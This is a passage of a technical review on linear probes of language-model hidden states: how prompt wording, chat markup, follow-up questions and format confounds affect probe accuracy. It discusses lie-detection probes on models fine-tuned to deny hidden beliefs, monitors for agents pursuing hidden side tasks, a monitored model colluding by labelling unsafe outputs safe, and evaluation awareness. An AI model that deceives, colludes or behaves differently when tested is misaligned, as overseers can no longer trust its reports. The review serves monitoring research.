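The scoring also makes the spread for CCS look smaller, because picking the better of the two readings keeps CCS from scoring below 50% on a test set, while the model's own answers can score lower. Sampling error, on the other hand, adds to the spread. Most test sets had 400 examples, which gives an accuracy of 71% a standard error of about 2.3 points. If every prompt had its own random examples, chance alone would produce much of a 3.2-point spread. The noise is smaller if the prompts share their examples, since a hard example tends to be hard in any wording. Still, we can't treat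 the gap between 3.2 and 2.4 as a real difference between the two kinds of probe.

Training on more varied data didn't reliably help either. For T5, one of the five models, the spread rose from 3.0 to 6.0 points when the CCS probe was trained on all ten datasets together.

### Random words and rewordings

A deeper problem with CCS than its spread is that its loss doesn't single out truth, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a film review mentions a dog, and let h be 1 if a question has it and 0 if not. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of zero, because the two probabilities add to 1 and one of them is always 0. A probe that tracks truth can't have a lower loss. What a CCS probe learns depends on which property is most prominent in the hidden states,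 and the template affects that.

They demonstrated this with two irrelevant words. Their standard template showed a film review, then "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is" and one of the two labels. The modified version added a full stop and then "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Because the word was assigned at random and was the same whichever label followed the review, it carried no information about the review.

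On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, CCS fell to chance at classifying sentiment, as did two simpler unsupervised methods, k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most. PCA and k-means instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed". The CCS results depended on the random starting values of the probe's weights, and a substantial number of the 50 starts gave a probe that identified the word with 100% accuracy.

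Both inputs in a pair end in the same word, so a fixed "Banana" vector added to both would push p⁺ and p⁻ in the same direction, and the loss would penalize a probe that used it. PCA and k-means worked on the difference between the two states in each pair, where such a vector cancels out. The word must therefore have interacted with the label for CCS to learn it, so that the difference between "positive. Banana" and "negative. Banana" differed from that between "positive. Shed" and "negative. Shed". If Farquhar and colleagues had centred the "Banana" and "Shed" inputs separately, they would have removed the part of this interaction that is the same for all reviews. But that requires knowing about the distracting feature, and the experiment represents cases where nobody does.

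The effect of the random words varied by dataset and model. On a topic-classification dataset, Chinchilla's states separated the topics more strongly than the random words, and PCA and k-means still classified the topics well. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the random words, although some CCS probes still learned them.

Farquhar and colleagues report that supervised probes worked well in all their experiments, as we'd expect, since a random word doesn't help predict the labels. But they scored those probes on the same examples used to train them. A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples closely and still do worse on new ones, so this is weak evidence that labels solve the problem.

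If a researcher assigns each piece of content to one of two templates at random, the template becomes a random two-way feature, like "Banana" and "Shed", and an unsupervised probe may learn it. CCS's per-prompt centring protects against the shared part of this effect, provided that the researcher centres each template separately.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested more realistic changes in wording than the random words, comparing three natural templates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default template contained a question, an answer and a request to judge whether the answer was true or false. The "literal" template began with instructions to take questions literally, research them carefully and avoid common myths. The "professor" template presented the same text as instructions given to a Professor Smith.

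On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes did poorly with the default template. They did better with either of the others, and PCA and k-means improved most. The differences were less systematic for T5-FLAN-XXL and for T5-11B, where the probes mostly scored at chance. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge wouldn't be affected by such details.

That argument is weaker than the one based on random words. A warning about myths is relevant to questions about myths, and because it comes before the question, it can change how the model processes everything after it. The longer templates may have led the model to reach more accurate verdicts, in which case the probes should have done better. The experiment also trained new probes for each template, so it measured how sensitive the results were to the template but did not test whether a probe trained on one template works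 on another.

A separate check found no major difference between probes trained on a single template and probes trained on several. A single template was slightly worse for two of the three models on a set of yes-or-no questions. For Chinchilla on film reviews, it was slightly better, and results varied less between random starts.

### Recent measurements

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) make the clearest claim that wording hardly matters inside a model, in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*. They suspected that much of the known sensitivity to prompts comes from prompts that don't state the task. For each of three datasets, they collected ten minimal prompts, which contain no instruction, and ten instruction prompts, which describe the task and list the possible labels. They used three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each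 in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

The wording made a large difference to the models' own answers. Base Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct label the higher probability for 69.2% of film-review sentences with minimal prompts and 85.4% with instruction prompts. The spread across the ten prompts was 7.3 points for minimal prompts and 4.3 points for instruction prompts.

Pecher and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden states at each layer. In the middle layers, the probes were accurate with both instruction prompts and poorly specified ones, and instruction prompts had only a small advantage in most cases. They conclude that a poorly specified prompt has only a marginal effect on the model's internal representations and causes problems in the final layers.

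The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The researchers appear to have trained and tested each probe on the same prompt, so every probe could adapt to its own wording. They also averaged accuracy over the ten prompts of each kind. That average shows whether instructions help overall, but individual prompts can differ by many points even when the two averages match. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, instruction prompts gave markedly better probes for Llama 3.1.

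Their account of the final layers also has a problem. In most models, probe accuracy peaked around layer 20 and then fell, eventually to about chance. But a model computes its label scores from the last layer in one linear step, and with instruction prompts those scores classified 85.4% of the film reviews correctly. If the probes read the same token, a linear classifier with that accuracy must have existed in the last layer, and the training procedure may have failed to find it.

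A test on unseen templates gave a much less reassuring result. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, studied whether a probe trained on one model can work on another, and varied the prompt in a side experiment. They trained probes on six chat models with a standard multiple-choice prompt and applied them unchanged to two variants of that prompt. The minimal variant contained only the question, the options and "Answer:", while the verbose one added a system prompt with detailed instructions. The questions came from TruthfulQA, MMLU and SciQ, a set of science questions, each in a two-choice and a four-choice version.

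All the probes read the last token before the model's answer. Some had to predict which option the model would choose, and others had to predict which option was correct. The large losses came with the minimal prompt and the correct answer:

| Probe for the correct answer | Mean AUROC with the standard prompt | Change with the minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe, same model | 93.4 | −11.1 points |
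| Anchored probe, same model | 93.7 | −8.1 points |
| Anchored probe from another model | 89.6 | about 1.1 points |

The first column shows the average AUROC across the six sets of questions, multiplied by 100. An anchored probe uses the angles between the hidden state and the states of 300 reference examples instead of the hidden state itself, which makes its input comparable across models.

The AUROC understates how badly a monitor would be affected. Bakker and Louizos also measured recall at a 10% false-positive rate, which is the share of positive examples a probe catches when its threshold wrongly flags one in ten negatives. For ordinary probes, this recall fell by 23.7 points.

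A constant offset can't explain this, because in a two-choice task it doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate stay the same. For ordinary linear probes, the minimal prompt must have shifted the states for different questions by different amounts along the probe's direction, so subtracting an average state wouldn't have restored the order.

The last row of the table shows that anchored probes from other models, which were also trained on the standard prompt, ranked the answers almost as well under the minimal prompt as under the standard one. The states therefore still contained the information, but the model's own probe no longer detected it. Even if the whole 1.1-point change was a loss, the probes from other models would still have an AUROC of about 88.5 under the minimal prompt, compared with 85.6 for the models' own anchored probes.

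Bakker and Louizos tentatively suggest that a model's own probe picks up predictive but brittle features, and that a probe that works on a different model can't depend on them. Selection may also contribute, because for each target they used the source probe that had done best on the other models, so a brittle probe was less likely to be chosen. The same-model figure instead averages over the probes of all six models.

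Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* that a model's hidden states were nearly identical under different wordings of a cue. They interrupted Qwen3-8B partway through an arithmetic puzzle, appended a cue such as "Final answer:", let the model write its answer, and averaged the hidden states over the answer's tokens. They call this "answer probing", though it involves no trained classifier. Across 100 interrupted solutions and three wordings of the cue, the average cosine similarity between wordings was 0.9516.

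Vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9516 still differ noticeably. If they have equal length, they are 18 degrees apart, and the distance between them is 31% of their length. The hidden states of true and false statements may differ by less than that, in which case rewording a statement could move its hidden state further than changing its label would. In the same study, embeddings of different full responses to the same puzzle also had an average similarity of 0.95, and they were nearly useless for telling the solutions apart, with an AUROC of 0.57.

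The more convincing evidence from Fang and colleagues comes from using the averaged states to steer a search for varied solutions. The search found between 69.1% and 69.5% of the possible kinds of solution with each of the three cues.

### Why the results differ

Put side by side, most of these studies turn out to have run different experiments.

| Study | Change in the template | Kind of test | Result |
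|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | about nine prompts per dataset | mixed-template | spread of 3.2 points for CCS |
| Farquhar and colleagues | instruction placed before the question | same-template, no labels | clear gains for Chinchilla, less systematic differences for two T5 models |
| Pecher and colleagues | minimal or instruction prompts | same-template, as far as the description shows | similar mean accuracy in middle layers |
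| Bakker and Louizos | standard prompt to minimal prompt | unseen-template | loss of 11.1 points for the correct answer, usually a few at most for the model's own answer |
| Fang and colleagues | three short answer cues | no trained probe | cosine similarity of 0.95 |

The marginal effect and the 11.1-point loss are compatible findings. If a separate probe is trained for each prompt, every probe can do well on its own prompt and still fail on the others. Only Bakker and Louizos tested a probe on wording that wasn't in its training data.

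The effect of rewording a prompt may depend partly on how much of it changes. Fang and colleagues changed a few words and saw little effect, while Bakker and Louizos's minimal prompt removed instructions and had a large effect. But the minimal prompt did not affect all of their probes equally. Most probes for the model's own choice lost no more than a few points of AUROC, with the largest losses in the four-choice tasks, while probes for the correct answer lost 11.1 points on average. The models, questions and token position were the same, so the difference must come from the property the probes were trained to predict.

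A plausible explanation is that a model uses the same output weights to turn its last hidden state into scores for "A" and "B" whatever the prompt, so by the final layers its choice must lie along a direction that affects those scores. The ordinary probes use activations from a layer 80% of the way through the model, where this direction may already be in place. No similar constraint keeps the correct answer in a fixed direction when it differs from the answer the model is about to give.

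The token position probably matters too, although none of these studies varied it together with the wording. Fang and colleagues averaged states over the answer the model had just written. When two cues led to the same answer, they were comparing states from identical tokens, which we'd expect to be similar. CCS also used states from the answer word, at the end of the input. Bakker and Louizos instead used the state just before the answer, from which the model predicts the start of its reply, and different instructions may call for different beginnings.

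To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train a probe on each template and test it on all the others, for at least two properties and two token positions, with and without centring. Ten templates would give 90 scores for each combination of property, position and centring, and computing them takes little compute once the hidden states have been saved.

### With and without chat markup

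There is even less controlled evidence on chat markup. None of the studies in this section tests the same trained probe on the same content with and without the chat template. Bakker and Louizos used chat formatting throughout and varied the wording inside it. Dong and colleagues switched to plain text, but they also switched from a chat model to its base version, so any difference could come from either change.

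The closest substitute is Pecher and colleagues' comparison of model outputs. They ran the instruction-tuned models on the same prompts with and without chat markup. They scored the models first by comparing the probabilities of the two label words as the next token, and then by letting the model write up to 50 tokens and searching them for a label. The table gives accuracy on film-review sentences with instruction prompts, with the spread across ten prompts in brackets.

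| Model | Label probabilities, no markup | Label probabilities, chat markup | Written answer, no markup | Written answer, chat markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1% (0.5) | 85.8% (9.8) | 91.3% (1.3) | 92.7% (0.4) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.6% (4.3) | 75.9% (12.6) | 71.1% (19.5) | 87.3% (3.7) |
| Llama 2 13B | 89.5% (3.1) | 49.1% (0.0) | 32.7% (21.9) | 77.7% (24.8) |

The label comparison works much like a probe, although these results aren't probe scores. The model gives "positive" a higher probability than "negative" when its last hidden state lies on one side of a fixed boundary set by its output weights. The comparison is therefore a linear classifier that nobody trained for the task and that stays the same when the markup changes.

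With chat markup, this fixed classifier became less accurate in all three models, while the written answers improved. The models could evidently still judge the reviews, so the loss must come from where and how the classifier reads the verdict. The extreme case is Llama 2, whose accuracy was 49.1% under all ten prompts, which suggests that it favoured the same label for every review. On average it gave the two label words probabilities of 1.5% and 1.4%, so it would probably have begun its reply with another token.

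A trained probe could do better than the fixed linear readout, since it can use any direction to read the verdict. The figures therefore show that chat markup can make a fixed linear readout fail without impairing the model's judgement, but they don't measure how often it makes a trained one fail.

A direct test would need to separate the effect of the markup from the effect of reading a different last token, which Zhao and colleagues found can by itself change what a probe detects. A researcher could read both versions at the statement's full stop, where any change in the score would have to come from the user header or the system prompt.

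Averaging over all the tokens doesn't avoid the problem. If a chat template adds 10 tokens to a 10-token statement, half of the averaged vector comes from the markup. For a 490-token conversation, the share is 2%. Even if every markup token had the same hidden state each time, the markup would shift the average much more for short texts than for long ones. Subtracting the template's average state wouldn't correct this.

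## Adding a question so that the model computes the property

Some templates make probes more accurate. In elicitation, a researcher chooses the template so that the model computes the property at the token the probe reads. For example, the researcher might add "Did the reviewer like the film? Answer:" after a film review, so that the model has to determine whether the reviewer liked the film to predict the next token.

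### Linear Artificial Tomography

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, built this idea into a method they called Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT). Its general template for a concept is

`Consider the amount of <concept> in the following: <stimulus> The amount of <concept> is`

In Zou and colleagues' template, the concept's name appears before and after the content, and the input stops where the model would state the amount of the concept. They saved the last token's hidden state for each text, paired the texts, and subtracted one state from the other within each pair. They scored each new text by its position along the main direction that PCA found in these differences. They used labels only to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction meant "more".

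The random-word experiments in the previous section showed that PCA, which uses no labels, can pick up an irrelevant difference between texts. Asking the model about truthfulness should make truthfulness the main difference at the last token. Zou and colleagues report that without the template, texts in which the concept was prominent didn't reliably produce a clear signal. Even with the template, a small fraction of runs scored far below average when PCA picked up superficial features of the sampled texts.

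"Representation Engineering" tested LAT on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with three Llama 2 chat models. Picking the answer to which the model gave the highest probability was 32.3% accurate on average. Asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words raised this to 47.2%, and LAT raised it to between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on the texts used to find the direction. Asking for a rating therefore accounted for more than half of LAT's average improvement over picking the most probable answer. It added 29 points for the 70-billion-parameter model but only 1 point for the 7-billion-parameter one, for which LAT added at least 24 points over the same baseline.

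### Prompted probing, step by step

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, kept the question and replaced PCA with a supervised linear probe. They call this prompted probing, and it has four steps:

1. Turn the passage into plain text. If it is a conversation with special chat markers, write "User:" and "Assistant:" as ordinary words instead.
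2. Put this text in a single user message together with a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, and ask for "Yes" or "No".
3. Add the assistant header, run the model, and save the hidden state at the last token.
4. Train a logistic regression on the saved states and their labels.

In the first step, the model receives the monitored conversation as quoted material, which keeps it separate from the monitoring request. One version of the template names the category before the passage and asks about it again afterwards, while the suffix-only version mentions it only afterwards. For comparison, Tillman and Mossing trained ordinary probes on the passages without a question.

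The model was an earlier snapshot of ChatGPT-4o, and most experiments used a layer 75% of the way through it. There were four tasks:

| Task | Content | Test set (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | passages that experts labelled for content moderation | 149 / 373 |
| Violence | the same passages | 222 / 300 |
| Hallucination | the model's own answers to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4o | 1,013 / 1,017 |
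| Sentiment | film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes | 871 / 835 |

Prompted probes had a higher AUROC than ordinary last-token probes, and the gap was widest with few labelled examples. The suffix-only template improved the probes almost as much as the one that also named the category at the start.

Tillman and Mossing then trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and made a similar split between single messages and multi-turn conversations. In all four comparisons (two for harassment and two for violence), prompted probes generalized at least as well as ordinary probes that scored the same on familiar data. The question stayed the same, so the results measure transfer to new content, not to new templates.

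The moderation test sets are small enough for sampling error to matter. With 149 positive and 373 negative examples, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.018, and splitting the test set by language or format increases that error. A difference of one or two points between two methods on harassment could therefore be noise.

### What the extra tokens cost

An ordinary probe uses hidden states that the model already computed while producing its reply. Prompted probing needs more computation, and how much more depends on where the question goes. Let L be the length of the conversation, q the length of the question, and N the number of categories to monitor. The table shows how many additional tokens the model must process for a conversation of 1,000 tokens and a question of 40.

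| Method | Additional tokens | One category | Ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question added to the original conversation | Nq | 40 | 400 |
| Plain-text copy, question after it | L + Nq | 1,040 | 1,400 |
| Plain-text copy, question before and after it | N(L + q) | 1,040 | 10,400 |

A question after the passage leaves the passage's hidden states unchanged, so the model can process the passage once and reuse the stored results for all ten questions. If the category's name comes first, the model has to process the passage again for each category. For this reason, Tillman and Mossing used the suffix-only template in their main experiments.

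They did not test the method in the second row, which uses the fewest resources of those that add a question. It keeps the conversation in its original chat format, and researchers who study lying use it to ask a model about its previous reply.

### Follow-up questions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tried such a follow-up in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained a probe on ordinary text and applied it to the states after a question such as "was your response deceptive?" Tillman and Mossing report that it performed strongly and often beat methods that had access only to the model's text. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that this probe and similar ones had no follow-up questions in their training data. The previous section gives reasons to expect a probe to perform worse on a template it wasn't trained on.

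Cooney and colleagues instead included the follow-up question when training a probe. They told models to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it, and asked which country a famous city is in. After the reply, they asked whether the model had lied and trained the probe on the hidden state at its "Yes" or "No". Models that were honest and models that denied lying both answer "No", so the word alone isn't enough to determine the label.

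They compared it with a probe modelled on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' main one, which doesn't use a follow-up question. They tested both on models that lied because they were prompted to, and on models that Cooney and colleagues had fine-tuned to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender.

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
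|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without follow-up question | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| With follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest replies, and the table gives medians. On trained lies, the follow-up probe had a clear advantage in balanced accuracy but none in AUROC. The question therefore left the scores better placed relative to a threshold that Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary instructions, possibly because every input ended with the same question and a one-word reply. It doesn't seem to have made these lies easier to rank above honest replies.

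The effect of a follow-up also varies between models. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) added an exchange in which the user asks whether the model responded truthfully and the model says yes. For Llama, this made no difference on one dataset, helped slightly on another and helped a lot on a third. For Qwen, it lowered AUROC by a small to moderate amount.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, included follow-up questions in most of their 163,016 training transcripts. They also wrote the model's reply themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No.", and subtracted one probe score from the other. The subtraction cancels out anything about the transcript that raises both scores equally, much as it does with the paired inputs in CCS.

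Hollinsworth and colleagues used probes to monitor AI agents for hidden side tasks. Across three questions, AUROC varied by up to 0.33 for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, but by at most 0.06 for Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more. In one of the two test environments, general questions produced false alarms on long episodes, so the researchers asked specifically about actions towards "a hidden side task". However, someone monitoring a real agent may not know what kind of misbehaviour to ask about.

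### A suffix that doesn't ask about the property

Extra text after the content can help a probe even if the text doesn't mention the property. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from the last token of the user's message in Llama 3.1 8B. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe detected 97.4% of malicious prompts. When they added an average of 3.3 typing errors per message, mostly near the end, it detected 85.4%.

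A typo rotated the hidden state at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average across three models, but the effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. David and colleagues therefore added a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's message and trained a new probe at the end of it. The model then replied to the original message as usual, without the suffix.

| Probe | Recall without typos | Recall with typos | Loss |
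|---|---|---|---|
| End of user's message | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 points |
| End of user's message, typos in the training data | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 points |
| End of fixed suffix | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 points |

The suffix removed 95% of the loss. Pooling worked about as well against these errors. Averaging the last 16 tokens of the message lost 0.9 points, and three probes that pooled over the whole message lost at most 0.5. The recall figures come from one layer of one model, and typos spread through the whole message are harder for pooled probes to handle.

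The suffix also helped when there were no typos, reducing the share of malicious prompts that the probe missed from 2.6% to 0.7%. But Tillman and Mossing added a question, moved the probe to a new token and turned conversations into plain text all at once, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from asking about the property. A control with an irrelevant question of the same length would have helped to separate these effects.

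### Present in the original states, or computed on request?

If a probe finds a property only when the model is asked about it, the researcher may not have learned anything about the model's ordinary processing. For example, if a model is asked whether a text contains an even number of commas, a probe after the question might find the answer, but that wouldn't show that the model counts commas whenever it processes text.

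When the question is a fixed suffix, its hidden states depend on the content only through the content's own hidden states, so it can't add information about the content. It makes the model transform and combine the information already in those states, using knowledge stored in its weights. That information was also in the raw text, so it is more useful to ask whether a simple probe could have read the property from the model's states without the question.

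A question could help in several ways. The property may already be easy to read at an earlier token, and the question brings it to the last one. It may be readable at the last token but mixed with so much other information that a probe needs many labeled examples to find it. Or the model may compute the property only after the question.

Tillman and Mossing's results favour the first two explanations for their tasks. With enough labelled examples, ordinary last-token probes could do better than the model's own answers to the question. They also tested probes that searched all the passage's tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into many separate features. With plenty of labels, these probes did about as well as prompted probes, without any question. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question mainly makes the model gather information already spread across the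 passage, and that knowledge in the weights that only a question can bring out may not matter much for these tasks.

But equal scores don't prove that the two kinds of probe detect the same thing. The hallucination task included only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. An ordinary probe might learn which topics the model tends to get wrong, while a prompted probe might use the model's judgement about the particular answer. Keeping the test questions out of the training data stops a probe from memorizing individual questions, but the probe can still rely on their topics.

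*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tests the distinction more directly, using information about a word's letters. In 16 models, it compares probes on the word in a neutral sentence with probes on the last token of the prompt, with and without a question. It also splits the question's effect into the parts due to a generic frame, a question about the wrong property and a question about the right one. It finds that information about the letters is stored at the word regardless of the prompt, and that the question also drives a late signal, which grows with model size. A model can therefore store a property at one token and also compute it at another in response to a question.

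Different results therefore support different claims about the model when nobody asks the question:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe on the content works without a question | The property, or something correlated with it, is easy to read during ordinary processing |
| A probe works only after the question | The model can work out the property when asked; whether it does so otherwise remains open |
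| A relevant question helps more than an irrelevant one | The content of the question matters, not only the extra tokens |
| An ordinary probe works given many more labels | The question makes the property easier to find, but isn't necessary |
| The model answers the question correctly | The model can work out the property and report it |

Even the first result doesn't show how much the information shapes the model's states, as *Beyond Decodability* (2026) argues.

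### Reading the answer instead

If the prompt contains a yes-or-no question, a researcher can use the model's answer directly. Tillman and Mossing subtracted the model's score for "No" from its score for "Yes" and used the difference as a classifier. Like the label comparison in the previous section, this is a fixed linear readout that needs no training. A prompted probe reads an earlier layer, and training on labels determines its direction.

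The model's answer was a strong baseline, especially when labels were scarce. It also matched or beat LAT, unlike in Zou and colleagues' experiments. Tillman and Mossing suggest that GPT-4o's greater capability may explain the difference. That would fit the Llama 2 results, where asking was more useful with the largest model than with the smallest. With enough labels, all the supervised probes could beat the answer, by a particularly large margin in detecting hallucinations. A classifier that combined the prompted probe with the answer did no better than the stronger of the two.

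Labelled examples didn't help the model's answers in the same way. Tillman and Mossing put between 1 and 32 solved examples in the prompt and saw no improvement. On the moderation tasks, more examples tended to make the answers worse. The moderation passages often ran to hundreds of tokens, so the longer prompts may have been part of the problem.

A probe may be more accurate than the model's answer because its training labels show it where to draw the line, for instance what the moderators counted as harassment, and not because the model is withholding something. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026), the best commercial model identified which words a speaker had stressed with 60.5% accuracy on a three-way scale, while a linear probe on Qwen3.8 27B reached 66.7%. Always choosing each word's most common label scored 62.0%. The two results come from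 different models, and only the probe was trained on the labels. But on a development set, putting 500 examples in the prompt raised accuracy only from 60.5% to 63.5%.

A model's answer sometimes predicts its behavior better than a probe does. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) tried to predict which of five ingredients a model would leave out of a recipe. A probe on the prompt's last token beat the base rate for only two of the five ingredients, while the model's own report beat it for four. The probe was trained on 900 dishes, and the test set had only 100. According to *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025), cases like this can arise when a model can follow the prompt or use explicit structure in the input without forming a representation that suits the chosen probe. So a failed probe doesn't show that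 the model lacks the information.

Both methods can inherit a bias from the prompt. Zou and colleagues tested a task on which of two scenarios is more pleasant, and added a user's opinion about the right answer to the prompt. The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model's own ratings fell from 80.3% to 57.7%. LAT's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% at the word "happiness", a few tokens earlier in the template. The state just before an answer may be more strongly tied to what the model is about to say. But on a set of science questions, LAT lost more accuracy at the earlier token than at the last one for the largest model.

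### When the model responds to being monitored

A monitoring question also reveals to the model that the conversation is being checked. Tillman and Mossing worry that a model might collude with the system it monitors by labelling unsafe outputs as safe, particularly if the two share weights. The question could trigger this behaviour, and a prompted probe could then fail along with the model's answer. A probe on the original conversation can't trigger it because it adds nothing to the input.

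They take their strong results on hallucination as evidence that this isn't yet a problem, since the model was in effect reporting on its own errors. But a model can answer an obscure question wrongly because it lacks the information, in which case there is nothing to conceal. Tillman and Mossing acknowledge that neither their work nor Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' tests a model under strong pressure to collude.

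Probes can do worse on models trained to deny a hidden goal or belief. Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when models were given the gender secret in a prompt, but a lower one on the trained versions, so the fine-tuning probably caused the drop. Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on seven models from the same project and one of their own. One of their probes, which had access to several layers and tokens, had a median AUROC of 0.908. Using the relative probabilities of the admitting and denying replies, without any probe, gave 0.913. Those probabilities largely separated the false denials from the true ones, even though the models had denied their goals in words.

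None of these models had been trained against the probe or the follow-up question. Also scoring the conversation's own tokens with an ordinary probe can guard against some of this risk, since a later question can't change that score.

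## When format stands in for the property

A format confound is a feature of the template or layout that correlates with the label, so a probe can use it instead of the property. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents that someone is testing it. The positive examples come from exam benchmarks, where every question has lettered options, and the negative examples come from chat logs, where such options are rare. A probe that detects lettered options would classify nearly every example correctly.

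Template sensitivity is easier to notice than a format confound, because the score changes when the template does. A confounded probe can score perfectly on new questions from the same benchmarks, on other benchmarks with lettered options, and on chat logs from another website. These tests, like cross-validation, keep the same pairing of format and label. Exposing the confound requires test examples that break the pairing, such as a chat request written with lettered options.

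### A four-cell example

In this example, hidden states have two coordinates. The first is 1 for evaluation prompts and −1 for prompts from deployment, meaning ordinary use. The second is 3 for a benchmark layout and −3 for casual text. Context and layout can combine in four ways, but the usual training set contains only benchmark-style evaluations and casual deployment prompts.

A simple probe takes as its direction the average positive state minus the average negative state. With the two usual cells, this is (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6), which points the same way as w = (1, 3). With all four cells, the layouts average out and the difference is (2, 0), which can be rescaled to w = (1, 0). Both probes label a prompt "evaluation" if its score is above 0.

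| Cell | State | Score, two-cell probe | Score, four-cell probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark layout | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Deployment, casual layout | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| Evaluation, casual layout | (1, −3) | −8 (wrong) | 1 |
| Deployment, benchmark layout | (−1, 3) | 8 (wrong) | −1 |

The two-cell probe is perfect on the cells it trained on and wrong on the other two, because layout contributes nine times as much to its scores as context. But the states encode the context perfectly in all four cells, so the errors don't mean the information is missing.

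Now suppose the model doesn't encode context, and the first coordinate is always 0. The two-cell probe would use layout alone and give all four cells the same labels as before, so we can't use its results to determine whether the model represents context. We can determine this with the four-cell design, because the average states for evaluation and deployment would now be identical and a probe would do no better than chance.

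### Evaluation awareness and benchmark layout

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. It matters for safety because test results are a poor guide to how a model behaves outside tests if it behaves differently there. Researchers have looked for it with probes that separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, but the two kinds of prompt usually differ in format.

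Some studies check for this. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens. Such baselines can show that a probe does more than measure length, but they cover only the features the researchers thought to test.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated context from format by using prompts for all four combinations of evaluation or deployment context and benchmark or casual format. The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from the question sets MMLU, ARC (school science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The casual deployment prompts were the first messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats with ChatGPT. The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote suitable ShareGPT messages as exam items to produce deployment prompts in benchmark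 format. The casual evaluation prompts were the first turns of dialogues in MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations.

The benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages. To prevent a probe from using this difference, Devbunova sorted the benchmark prompts into 30 length ranges and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each. This left 1,076 examples per class.

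The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's state in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained on the two usual cells, and the paired probe was trained on all four. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24.

| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
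| Deployment, casual format | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Evaluation, casual format | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe made the same errors as the two-cell probe in the example, and results at other layers were nearly identical. Devbunova also had the ShareGPT messages rewritten in a formal, academic tone without a benchmark layout, and the probe classified about 0% of them as "evaluation". The probe was therefore responding to the prompt's structure rather than its formality.

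The rewriting introduced an artefact of its own, because DeepSeek-V3 had filled in answers for some of the exam items, and real benchmark prompts don't contain answers. Before Devbunova removed them, the standard probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as "evaluation".

These results make it very likely that the standard probe relied on layout. They don't show that the model lacks a representation of context, and Devbunova doesn't claim that they do.

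### What the paired probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation once format no longer predicted the label. But the experiment varied only format independently of context, not source. Both deployment cells come from ShareGPT, and neither evaluation cell does. A probe that recognized ShareGPT content would get the same scores as one that recognized deployment. Rewriting wouldn't hide this content, because DeepSeek-V3 was instructed to preserve each message's intent and information.

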